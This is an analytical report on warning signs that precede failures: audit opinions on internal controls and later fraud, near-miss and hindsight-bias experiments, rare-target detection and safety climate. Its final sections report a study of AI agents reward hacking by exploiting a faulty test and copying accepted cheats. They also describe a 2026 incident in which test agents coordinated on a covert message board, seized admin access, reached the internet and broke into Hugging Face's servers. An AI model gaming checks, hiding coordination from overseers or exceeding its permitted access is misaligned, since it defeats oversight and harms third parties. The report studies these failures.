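Knowing the outcome can also change how people judge the controls. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) discusses an earlier survey in which auditors were more likely to describe a client's controls as weak if they had dealt with fraud there. But auditing standards treat a deliberate misstatement as a sign of weak controls, so the fraud itself may have led the auditors to call the controls weak. A fair test needs judgements that people recorded before they knew about any fraud.

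### What section 404 requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies including Enron and WorldCom. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) describes the two duties in section 404. Part (a) requires managers to assess every year whether their controls over financial reporting work, and part (b) requires the company's outside auditor to test those controls and give an opinion on them. Managers cannot call the controls effective if even one material weakness exists at the end of the financial year.

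Auditors' opinions give researchers the comparison that case investigations lack. Auditors report on every company that part (b) covers, including those that never get into trouble, and they date their opinions. A researcher can sort the companies by whether auditors judged their controls weak or sound, then count how many in each group later have a scandal.

The data have gaps. Section 404 covers only financial reporting, so a company with a dangerous refinery could still get a clean opinion. Researchers who study physical safety have had to use other measures, such as staff surveys. Companies also do not have to report a weakness they fix before the year ends. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares do not need an auditor's opinion on their controls, and many newly listed companies are exempt for up to five years.

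### What followed 14,093 audit opinions

Experts had long disagreed about whether strong controls prevent accounting fraud. Several regulators thought they did, but sceptics replied that such fraud usually involves top managers, who can override the controls or collude to evade them. Some even argued that dishonest leaders would want strong controls, to stop dishonest subordinates from taking the proceeds, according to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017).

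Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017) published what they describe as the first evidence linking weak controls to accounting fraud that had not yet come to light. Their 2015 draft, which gives the full counts, covers 14,093 auditor opinions for financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007. Auditors reported at least one material weakness in 1,488 of them.

The researchers then looked for frauds that became public within three years of each opinion. They left out the first week, in case the auditor already knew of the fraud. They counted government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits that alleged deliberate misreporting, and found 127 separate cases. The chief executive or finance chief was among the accused in 115 of these. Companies may settle a lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the 127 may not have been frauds.

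The table counts 225 opinions for the 127 frauds because a single fraud could follow two or three yearly opinions on the same company.

| Auditor's opinion | Fraud revealed within three years | No fraud revealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material weakness | 36 | 1,452 | 1,488 |
| Controls effective | 189 | 12,416 | 12,605 |
| **Total** | **225** | **13,868** | **14,093** |

Fraud came to light after 2.4% of the opinions that reported a weakness (36 of 1,488) and 1.5% of the clean ones (189 of 12,605), a risk ratio of 1.6. This supports the strong claim, but a reported weakness is only a weak warning. An investor who avoided every company with one would have rejected about 40 companies with no known fraud for each company with a fraud. The investor would also have missed most of the frauds, because only 16% of the opinions issued before a fraud came to light (36 of 225) reported a weakness.

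The American Accounting Association gives a higher share, stating that weakness reports preceded 36 of the 127 frauds, or almost 30%. But 36 is the number of opinions, and more than one may concern the same fraud, so the true share is at most 28%. The association also mistakenly states that fraud followed 127 of about 1,500 weakness reports, or 8.5%, when most of the 127 frauds followed clean opinions.

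### Adjusting for differences between companies

The simple comparison probably understates the link. Large companies were more likely to have a fraud revealed and less likely to report a weakness, so they pushed up the fraud rate among companies with clean opinions. After Donelson and colleagues adjusted for size, sales growth, mergers and several other differences, a material weakness raised the chance of a fraud becoming public by 1.24 percentage points, or 78% of the average rate of 1.60%. The American Accounting Association puts the increase in the published version at 80% or 90%.

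The researchers also paired 1,406 of the opinions that reported a weakness with clean opinions on similar companies. Fraud followed 2.49% of the opinions that reported a weakness and 0.92% of the clean ones, a ratio of 2.7. Only 35 and 13 opinions were followed by fraud, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 5. The clean opinions also came only from companies with no reported weakness in any year of the study, which may have made the difference larger than an investor would have seen at the time.

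Brooks, in *Sarbanes-Oxley Is a Warning System for Fraud*, reports that McInnis compared the link between control weaknesses and fraud to the findings of medical studies on red meat. Eating red meat may double the risk of a certain cancer, but the risk remains low. The link may be stronger for mistakes in the accounts than for fraud alone. Donelson and his co-authors cite a working paper by Feng and Li, who found that companies with material weaknesses had to correct published accounts more than twice as often as others.

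It is harder to tell how much time a warning gives. The median gap between an opinion and the revelation of fraud was 464 days, but the researchers counted only frauds revealed within three years. If those frauds had come to light at random times within that period, the median would have been about 550 days. The figure therefore depends heavily on the length of the period they chose.

### Company-wide weaknesses and hidden frauds

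A material weakness might be connected to fraud in several ways. If a company has poor controls over recording its sales, a manager could record sales that never happened. If its controls are weak everywhere, for instance because its accounting staff are badly trained, any part of the accounts would be easier to manipulate. Or the weakness might not help the fraud at all, but be typical of companies with careless or dishonest managers.

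To choose between these explanations, the researchers separated company-wide weaknesses, such as unskilled accounting staff, poor conduct by senior managers or a missing internal audit function, from those confined to particular accounts or processes. Auditors had reported company-wide weaknesses in 917 opinions and only narrower ones in the other 571. Company-wide weaknesses more than doubled the odds that a fraud was already under way and would later come to light. Narrower weaknesses alone had no clear effect. Only five of the 27 hidden frauds at companies with a reported weakness were in an area the auditor had criticised.

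This fits the sceptics' point about override. A chief executive who can order a clerk to change the sales figures doesn't need a gap in the sales controls, but a competent finance team or an independent internal auditor makes the order riskier to give. The result is also useful in practice, because 748 of the 917 opinions mentioned accounting staff who were too few, unskilled or poorly trained. KPMG (2026) still lists such staffing problems among the leading causes of material weaknesses reported in 2025.

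The evidence on narrower weaknesses is less conclusive than the study's summary suggests. The estimate is so imprecise that narrower weaknesses could have cut the odds of fraud by more than half or more than doubled them. An investor could reasonably worry more about company-wide weaknesses, but the evidence doesn't show that narrower ones are harmless.

In about three quarters of the 36 cases, the fraud was already going on when the auditor reported the weakness, though the public did not yet know of it. Similarly, the first warnings at Wells Fargo appeared when customers already had false accounts. Investors could still have benefited from the auditor's report by selling their shares before the price fell.

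Donelson and colleagues found no significant link with frauds that started after the weakness report, and concluded that weak controls give managers an opportunity to commit fraud and are not just typical of dishonest companies. But their estimate for later frauds ranges from about a third less likely to almost three times as likely, so the study doesn't settle whether weak controls predict future frauds. Its evidence about hidden frauds is fairly good.

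### Whether the warning led people to the fraud

A reported weakness might seem to predict fraud only because it leads lawyers, regulators and auditors to investigate more closely. In that case, fraud would be just as common at companies with clean opinions but detected less often.

The researchers checked the link in three ways. It remained when they removed the three cases in which the lawsuit or enforcement action mentioned the weakness, and when they allowed for unusually high audit fees in the following year, a sign that the auditor was doing extra work. They also scored each company on signs of manipulation in its accounts, such as unusual sales growth. This score, which doesn't depend on anyone discovering a fraud, averaged 1.41 at companies with a weakness and 0.60 at similar companies without one.

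These checks make it less likely that closer scrutiny explains the whole link, but they do not rule it out, because a regulator can start an investigation in response to a weakness report and never mention the report. The score is also a doubtful substitute for actual fraud. It did not significantly predict fraud cases in the researchers' own model, though this was partly because the model already included sales growth.

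A clean opinion after a bad one is not very reassuring either. In the paired comparison, 18 of the 35 weakness reports that preceded a fraud were followed by a clean opinion before anyone exposed the fraud. Managers may have done just enough to satisfy the auditor. These frauds also took longer to come to light, but that may be because a fraud that stays hidden longer leaves time for another yearly opinion.

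### Weaknesses that companies did not report

Many of the clean opinions were probably wrong. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied companies that had restated, or corrected, accounts they had already published. They chose cases where the errors came from weak controls, so every company in the sample should have reported a material weakness. Only 32.4% had done so when they published the faulty accounts. The rest, and their auditors, had reported that the controls were effective.

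Many weakness reports therefore come after the mistake is public, when anyone can see that something went wrong with the controls. *Material weakness disclosures and restatement announcements* (He, Sarath and Wans, 2019) mentions a concern at the credit rating agency Moody's that such reports are lagging indicators.

Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report a weakness in time if they were large, needed to raise money from investors, paid their auditor a lot for services other than the audit, or used one of the biggest audit firms. Companies were more likely to report in time if they were in poor financial health, had new managers or a new auditor, or had auditors who put in more effort. A company about to sell shares would prefer a clean report, and a new manager might be more willing to expose a problem left by a predecessor. Some companies, though, may not have found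 the weakness.

Unreported weaknesses would make the link with fraud look weaker than it is, because some companies with poor controls would be counted as sound. As an illustration, if auditors reported only 32.4% of the material weaknesses across the 14,093 opinions, about 3,100 of the clean opinions would be wrong. If fraud followed those wrong opinions as often as it followed reported weaknesses, they would account for about 75 of the 189 frauds in that row of the table. The fraud rate at companies with truly sound controls would then fall from 1.5% to 1.2%, and the risk ratio would rise from 1.6 to 2.0.

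This is only a rough guide, because Rice and Weber studied companies with mistakes serious enough to need correcting. Companies whose weaknesses caused no restatement may report those weaknesses more or less often, and Rice and Weber say they do not know whether their results apply to such companies.

Missing reports also make it hard to judge whether controls are improving. Auditors reported a material weakness in 17% of the opinions in the 2004 group and 7% of those for 2007. Companies may have repaired their controls, but Rice and Weber found that the share of weaknesses reported in time also fell over the years, so some of the apparent improvement may come from weaknesses that went unreported.

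### Whether companies gain by reporting a weakness

Companies must by law report material weaknesses, but this requirement may do little if companies that don't report them fare better. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) compared what happened to companies after a restatement. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, the sample contained 659 companies, of which 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 admitted one only when they corrected their accounts, and the other 211 did not explicitly admit one even then.

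The companies that had reported a weakness in time generally fared worse. Shareholders were 5% to 10% more likely to bring a class action against them, and their top managers were 15% to 26% more likely to lose or leave their jobs. The SEC, which regulates US financial markets, was about 6% more likely to take action, though the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers allowed for the size of the misstatement, how long it had lasted and how the stock market reacted. They suggest that managers who have reported a weakness cannot later claim they didn't know about it.

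He and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about early reporting. They matched each restatement to a weakness report about the same accounting problem, then compared companies that had reported the weakness before the restatement with those that reported it at the same time or later. Shareholders were equally likely to sue both groups, but courts dismissed more of the lawsuits against the early reporters, which also paid much smaller settlements. However, the early reporters' share prices fell further when they announced the restatement.

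The two studies' findings on lawsuits seem to conflict, but the studies used different comparison groups. Rice and colleagues compared early reporters with all other companies, including the 211 that never explicitly admitted a weakness, while He and colleagues compared early reporters with late ones. He and colleagues also found that companies that never reported a weakness were less likely to be sued than those that reported one at any time.

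An invented example shows how both results could be true. Suppose shareholders sue 30% of early reporters, 30% of late reporters and 15% of companies that never report a weakness. Early reporters are then as likely to be sued as late reporters. But shareholders sue only 24% of the 314 late reporters and 211 non-reporters combined, so early reporters are more likely to be sued than the other companies as a group.

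The studies also measured different outcomes. A company that reports a weakness may be more likely to be sued and still pay less in the end, perhaps because it can show that it warned investors. But a smaller settlement mainly benefits the company, while a finance chief who reports a weakness is more likely to lose their job, so managers may have reason to avoid early reporting even if it is good for shareholders.

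Neither study can fully separate the effect of reporting a weakness from the effect of its seriousness. The worst weaknesses may be the easiest to find and the hardest to hide, so early reporters may have lost more managers because they had bigger problems. This explains their smaller settlements less well, since bigger problems should lead to larger settlements.

Both studies also begin with companies that had to correct their accounts. A manager who discovers a weakness doesn't know whether the company will have to do so. Reporting the weakness tends to lower the share price at once, while saying nothing may have no consequences. But a company that says nothing can still be accused of weak controls later. *Accounting Class Action Filings and Settlements*, a review of US lawsuits in 2011, found that more than 60% of accounting cases alleged weak controls. The company had announced a weakness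 by the time of the lawsuit in only 17% of those cases.

Rice and colleagues recommend stricter enforcement, but acknowledge that it would be difficult because judging controls involves so much discretion. Penalising every company that reports a weakness late might also punish some that honestly missed it. Anyone writing disclosure rules for AI companies will face similar difficulties.

### A proposal to require fewer audits

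In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from the auditor's opinion on their controls. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan in its current form, calculates that about 81% of the US companies in the SEC's analysis would then be exempt. Their managers would still have to assess the controls, so researchers would have to rely more on reports by the people with the strongest reasons to leave weaknesses out.

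There are respectable arguments for requiring fewer audits. In a GAO sample of companies that became subject to part (b), audit fees typically rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the first year. Cunningham (2025) told Congress that companies had come to design controls "for auditability rather than effectiveness". The charity's pre-signed cheques would pass that kind of test. Cunningham also pointed out that restatements remain common despite companies' compliance efforts.

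The opinions' modest link with fraud does not settle whether they are worth the money, because Donelson and his co-authors did not compare the opinions' benefits with their costs. Audit firms have a financial interest in the answer, and Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reports that they are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees.

GAO also looked at 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Among companies exempt from the auditor's opinion, 73% cited ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the companies that needed one. The gap could be due to chance, and GAO warns against applying the result to other companies. Every company in the sample had already made a serious mistake, so the figures don't measure whether exempt companies make more mistakes.

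### What a study of fined British firms can show

The Chartered IIA's review of 97 FCA fines also started with firms that had got into trouble. The fines that cited control failures totalled £1.03 billion. When publicising the review, the Chartered IIA argued that firms could have avoided more than £1 billion in fines "if they'd listened to their internal auditors" and acted quickly.

That goes further than the evidence supports. Some of the fined firms may have had no internal auditors to listen to. At Al Rayan Bank, internal auditors did not examine the financial crime unit for eight years. The institute represents internal auditors, so it has an interest in showing that their warnings were right. Its president writes that none of the cases explicitly criticised internal audit, but the review records that Starling Bank's internal auditors failed to challenge other departments robustly.

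Some individual cases do support the argument. Santander UK's internal auditors called for significant improvements to its money-laundering controls in 2012, and the bank found continuing weaknesses in 2014. The FCA fined it in 2022. At the credit reference company Equifax, the US parent's auditors found 7,500 serious security flaws in 2015, and 93% of the flaws on its internal systems had been open for more than 90 days. The Chartered IIA questions whether anyone passed this on effectively to the British subsidiary, whose customers' data was at risk.

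Researchers can use a sample of fined firms to study how warnings get lost and to disprove absolute claims, such as the claim that an internal audit function is enough to prevent a fine. To measure how much ignoring an auditor raises the risk of a fine, they would also need audit reports from firms that were not fined, which are hard to obtain because they are usually private.

The 54% figure is the share of fines that cited control failures, not the chance that a firm with weak controls will be fined. The yearly totals fell from £567 million in 2021 to £49 million in 2023, then rose to £122 million in 2025, but they don't measure whether controls are improving. A few large cases account for much of the 2021 total, and the totals also depend on which cases the FCA pursued and how quickly it finished them.

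In 2026, companies that apply the UK Corporate Governance Code began reporting on whether their internal controls work. This may eventually give researchers better British data, because they could compare the statements with later fines and scandals and include companies that had neither. But Hayes, in Board Agenda, notes that the new declaration lacks the force of a legal requirement, and that companies' existing statements about controls are often standard wording that does not match reality. If British companies are as reluctant to report weaknesses as the American ones that Rice and Weber studied, many will wrongly report that their controls work.

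## Experiments and staff surveys on how people treat warning signs

It is hard to tell from company records alone why people who knew of a weakness did nothing about it. Experimenters can give two groups the same information, change one detail and see whether the groups decide differently. But most of their participants are students or volunteers with little at stake, so the experiments are better evidence that a tendency exists than of how strong it is in a bank or refinery.

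### Near misses that look like successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss that chance helped keep from failing. Participants rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, and only the manager who failed received significantly different ratings. Since NASA staff took part, this is unlikely to be just a novice mistake.

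In later experiments, participants made the decisions themselves. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Across these experiments, people who knew about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. A manager could therefore give the same estimate as before and still take a risk he would previously have refused.

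Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable, depending on what stopped the harm. In the earlier example, a plant has three barriers, each of which fails one time in ten. Suppose a pressure surge gets through the first two and the third stops it. The chance of this is 0.9% if all three barriers work as designed (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and 9% if the first one is dead (1 × 0.1 × 0.9). A manager who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should feel less safe after this near miss, because the chance that the first barrier is dead has risen from 50% to 91%.

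A manager who notes only that the surge did no harm learns almost nothing, as the earlier clean-record calculation showed. The near miss does show that the third barrier still works at least some of the time.

How people describe a near miss to themselves also matters. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied why people are often unprepared for familiar hazards such as hurricanes. Their main result, quoted in the Schneier on Security blog post *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), is that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and make riskier decisions, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened tend to take more precautions.

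The details of a near miss can affect which way people read it. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) asked people how they would respond to a hurricane threat. Participants who had learned of an earlier near miss that did no damage were less likely to protect themselves than those who knew of no near miss, or of one with obvious bad effects. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic but did not change their general willingness to take risks.

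This suggests that a near-miss report should describe the damage and the failed barriers, not just record that nobody was hurt. Even visible damage may not be enough warning, since NASA's engineers had examined eroded seals for years before Challenger.

### Judging decisions by how they turned out

The lucky manager's good ratings are an example of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Suppose two clerks at the charity's bank make the same checks before each releases a payment, and one of the payments turns out to be fraudulent. Outcome bias would make the clerk who released it seem more careless than the other.

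In five studies, Baron and Hershey (1988, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*) asked undergraduates to evaluate medical decisions and gambles that other people had made. The students rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had.

The first of those studies had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports an online replication with 692 people, which again found the bias. The researchers registered their plan before collecting the data, which left them less freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

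Hindsight bias is a different error, in which an event seems more predictable once people know it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1975 with an account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. According to *Hindsight bias*, an article on the website GreaterWrong, five groups of students read the account and said what probability they would have given to each of four outcomes, such as a British victory or a stalemate. Fischhoff told four of the groups how the conflict had ended, but gave each a different ending. People who think they know the ending tend to give it a higher probability than people who have to guess.

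FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's results and two failures. The successful attempt, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the second experiment in Fischhoff's paper. One of the failures, from 2025, concluded that the original experiment was hard to replicate. The size of hindsight bias therefore seems to depend on the task, so it may not distort every investigation by the same amount.

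In an accident report, hindsight bias can make the danger look more obvious than it was, and outcome bias can make the managers' decisions look worse even if the report estimates the danger correctly. In an essay also called *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff recalls the influence of Roberta Wohlstetter's book about Pearl Harbor. It describes how people blamed a navy commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack. The list of alerts about Kerviel at Société Générale could also make the danger look more obvious than it was, because it leaves out alerts about honest traders.

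These biases weaken some of an investigator's findings more than others. JPMorgan's records showed that its investment office had exceeded a risk limit on 16 January 2012, and an investigator who knows about the later losses can still establish that date reliably. That knowledge is more likely to distort a judgment that the breach was obviously dangerous. To test that judgment, researchers could give independent experts the records up to that date, mixed with records of similar breaches that ended harmlessly, and ask which breaches they would have investigated.

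Fischhoff also distinguishes hindsight bias from what people can rightly learn from an outcome. After the explosion at Texas City, for example, engineers had good reason to think that overfilling the tower was more dangerous than they had believed. It would be hindsight bias only if they assumed that the operators had known this before the explosion.

### Why people miss rare signals

People can also miss a rare signal while they are looking for it. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, observers searched for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of the targets when 50% of displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If the charity's second signatory also missed 30% of frauds and checked 1,000 payments, 10 of them fraudulent, about three frauds would get through.

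The best evidence outside the laboratory that people miss more warning signs when the signs are rare comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old cases into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of these cases showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single test session and missed 12% of the cancers on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

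The radiologists knew that the second session was a test, so the sessions differed in more than the frequency of cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. The 30% figure is not a normal miss rate, because the sample included some cancers that radiologists had overlooked on the original mammogram.

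An organisation that is good at finding common problems can still be poor at finding rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The overall detection rate could therefore be high even when most of the rarest items are missed.

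Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many of the misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. Haste is a less convincing explanation for the misses by radiologists, who were following their normal reporting procedure. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

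Most of the remedies Wolfe and his colleagues tried had no effect, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, they improved detection only by adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also caused more false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards for different targets also helped people find more of the rare ones, though a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

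Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added extra targets to a search task and showed people where each one had been once they had responded. In one experiment, 32 undergraduates searched for a rare T or O among 24 similar letters. They found 68% of the real targets without the extra ones and 76% with them, with no significant increase in false alarms.

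The improvement did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. In another experiment, 67 undergraduates looked for both letters, but every planted target was the same letter. The students got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. A company that tests its clerks with duplicate invoices might teach them to catch duplicates but not invented suppliers. The same limit could apply to people who review alerts about AI systems.

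Planted targets may also help less in practice than in the laboratory. Each letter appeared in 10% of the displays, whereas only about 0.3% of women screened for breast cancer have it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not reveal more cancers than having two people read each mammogram. Airports already project fake weapons onto X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train screeners and measure their performance. These measurements would be useful even if they did not improve detection, because managers would know how many planted threats their staff miss.

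### Safety climate and later injuries

Laboratory experiments usually last a few hours at most, while workplace attitudes develop over years. Researchers measure these attitudes with safety climate surveys, which ask staff how seriously their organisation takes safety. If low scores usually came before injuries, the surveys would be a useful leading indicator. But injuries can also lower the scores, because people who have just seen a colleague hurt may lose faith in their managers. A survey taken at the same time as an injury count cannot show which came first.

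In their meta-analysis *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) combined the results of many earlier studies and found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate more strongly than its safety climate predicted injuries. Safety climate predicted injuries less strongly when researchers counted them over a longer period. Of the topics the surveys covered, managers' commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries.

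Two months before the explosion at the Texas City refinery, staff reported that they feared a catastrophe. Three workers had died there the previous year, so the fear could have been a reaction to those deaths, an accurate judgement of the remaining danger, or both. The possibility that it was accurate was reason enough to inspect the refinery.

Injury counts are a poor test of whether safety climate surveys can predict explosions, for the same reason that BP's falling injury rate was misleading. Managers who enforce rules about ladders and driving may convince staff that they care about safety, even if nobody tests the alarms. To test whether the surveys predict explosions, researchers would need to compare the answers with leaks, failed tests or near misses.

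BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports research co-written by business professor Peter Madsen on when people at NASA recognise near misses. They did so more often when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders emphasised the project's significance. Leaders' emphasis is therefore another influence on whether people treat a near miss as a warning. But important projects may also get closer scrutiny for other reasons, so the emphasis may not explain the whole difference.

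### How accepted cheating spreads among AI agents

Staff also learn what their organisation tolerates by seeing what happens to colleagues who break the rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a version of this among AI agents, AI models that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

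Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions banned tricks such as writing code that detected the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the code had passed an automatic check.

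Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw cheating that was accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 80% of all the agents. Another experiment compared three OpenAI models, and each figure in the table is based on 78 agents.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
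|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first model cheated often even without an example to copy. Vaid traced this kind of cheating to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents who read that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had not seen it. Cheating was still banned, but agents learned from the sentence that the system would not enforce the ban.

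Rejecting a cheat made other agents less likely to copy it, but some still did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats also cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. A control can therefore catch a violation and still help spread it if the violation stays where others can learn from it.

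Warnings worked much less well once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test, 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% when the record did not show whether the cheat had passed. In a separate experiment without acceptance labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating did carry over within a single conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only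 the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

Vaid compares these results with research showing that people break rules more often after seeing signs that others have done so. The results also resemble NASA's practice before Challenger, when managers kept a formal launch restriction but waived it for every flight. In both cases, people or agents could learn from experience that the written rule did not determine what happened.

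The comparison is weak in several ways. Vaid did not give the task to people, so nobody knows how many of them would have cheated. Agents running the same model are also more alike than 80 employees, so it is misleading to read 94% as the share of a workforce that would follow a bad example. The agents had no salaries or careers to protect. NASA's engineers came to accept the damage over years of flights, while an agent could change its behaviour after opening one file.

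Agents also got a working method from the record, which may have mattered as much as the permission. In one experiment, removing the acceptance labels but leaving the code visible reduced copying only from 81 to 74 of 84 agents. A bank employee, by contrast, may already know how to open false accounts, so learning that colleagues do it would mainly show that managers tolerate it.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a model will not always copy a cheat that it knows works. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company would therefore need to test each new model with other agents' work in view, because neither the developer's record nor the model's behaviour when working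 alone reliably shows whether it will copy cheats.

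## AI company incidents of 2026: who knew what, and when

The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated on invented tasks and harmed nobody. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a timeline of what its staff had noticed and decided before the breach. We can therefore examine the breach in much the same way as the failures at Société Générale and JPMorgan, although most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

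### Six weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet, and switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the agents' full ability. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

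OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces the trouble to May, when the company was training new research models. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board where agents could leave notes for one another. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

One OpenAI team knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes more broadly that OpenAI "knew in late May." But the leaders who handled a related incident in July were unaware of the message board, so the team's observation had either not reached them or not made an impression. The headline also overstates OpenAI's admission. The company wrote that the early signals could have led to an earlier response, which might or might not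 have prevented the breach.

On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity inside the research network. They traced it to one of the hacking tests and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before, but OpenAI's responders did not find evidence of this until 5 July.

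Late on 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. The next day, another alert led staff to unauthorised accounts and changes, which meant that agents had taken control of the service. Staff took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and rebuilt the service. On 6 July, staff reported the flaw to the software's developer. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

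Agents were back on the internet within about a day. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers, obtained credentials and copied four private collections of source code. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated at OpenAI's request, found that 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages on the board and that 700 of those agents had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

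Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's network. On 20 July, OpenAI staff connected the alert with the break-in Hugging Face had announced, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

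### The breakdown at each step

The table counts days from 11 July, when agents first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | What happened at OpenAI | Kind of breakdown | Days before or after the breach began |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Restrictions exist but do not work, and the warning brings no effective response | 46 before |
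| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to the agents and let the test continue | Nobody acts on a warning | 14 before |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of a service | Access controls exist but do not work | 6 before |
| 7 July | The tests resume after repairs | Staff fix the flaw but not the agents' behaviour | 4 before |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI does not notice the attack | Detection is missing or does not work | 0 to 2 after |
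| 19 July | An alert leads staff to stop the tests | The control works, but too late for Hugging Face | 8 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its part | None | 10 after |

The 46 days are far shorter than the two and a half years between the first warning and the loss at Société Générale. OpenAI still had enough time to act, because stopping the tests took its staff only a few hours once they decided to do it. The two weeks after 27 June are the most useful measure of the missed opportunity, because by then security staff knew about the problem and had to decide whether to stop the run.

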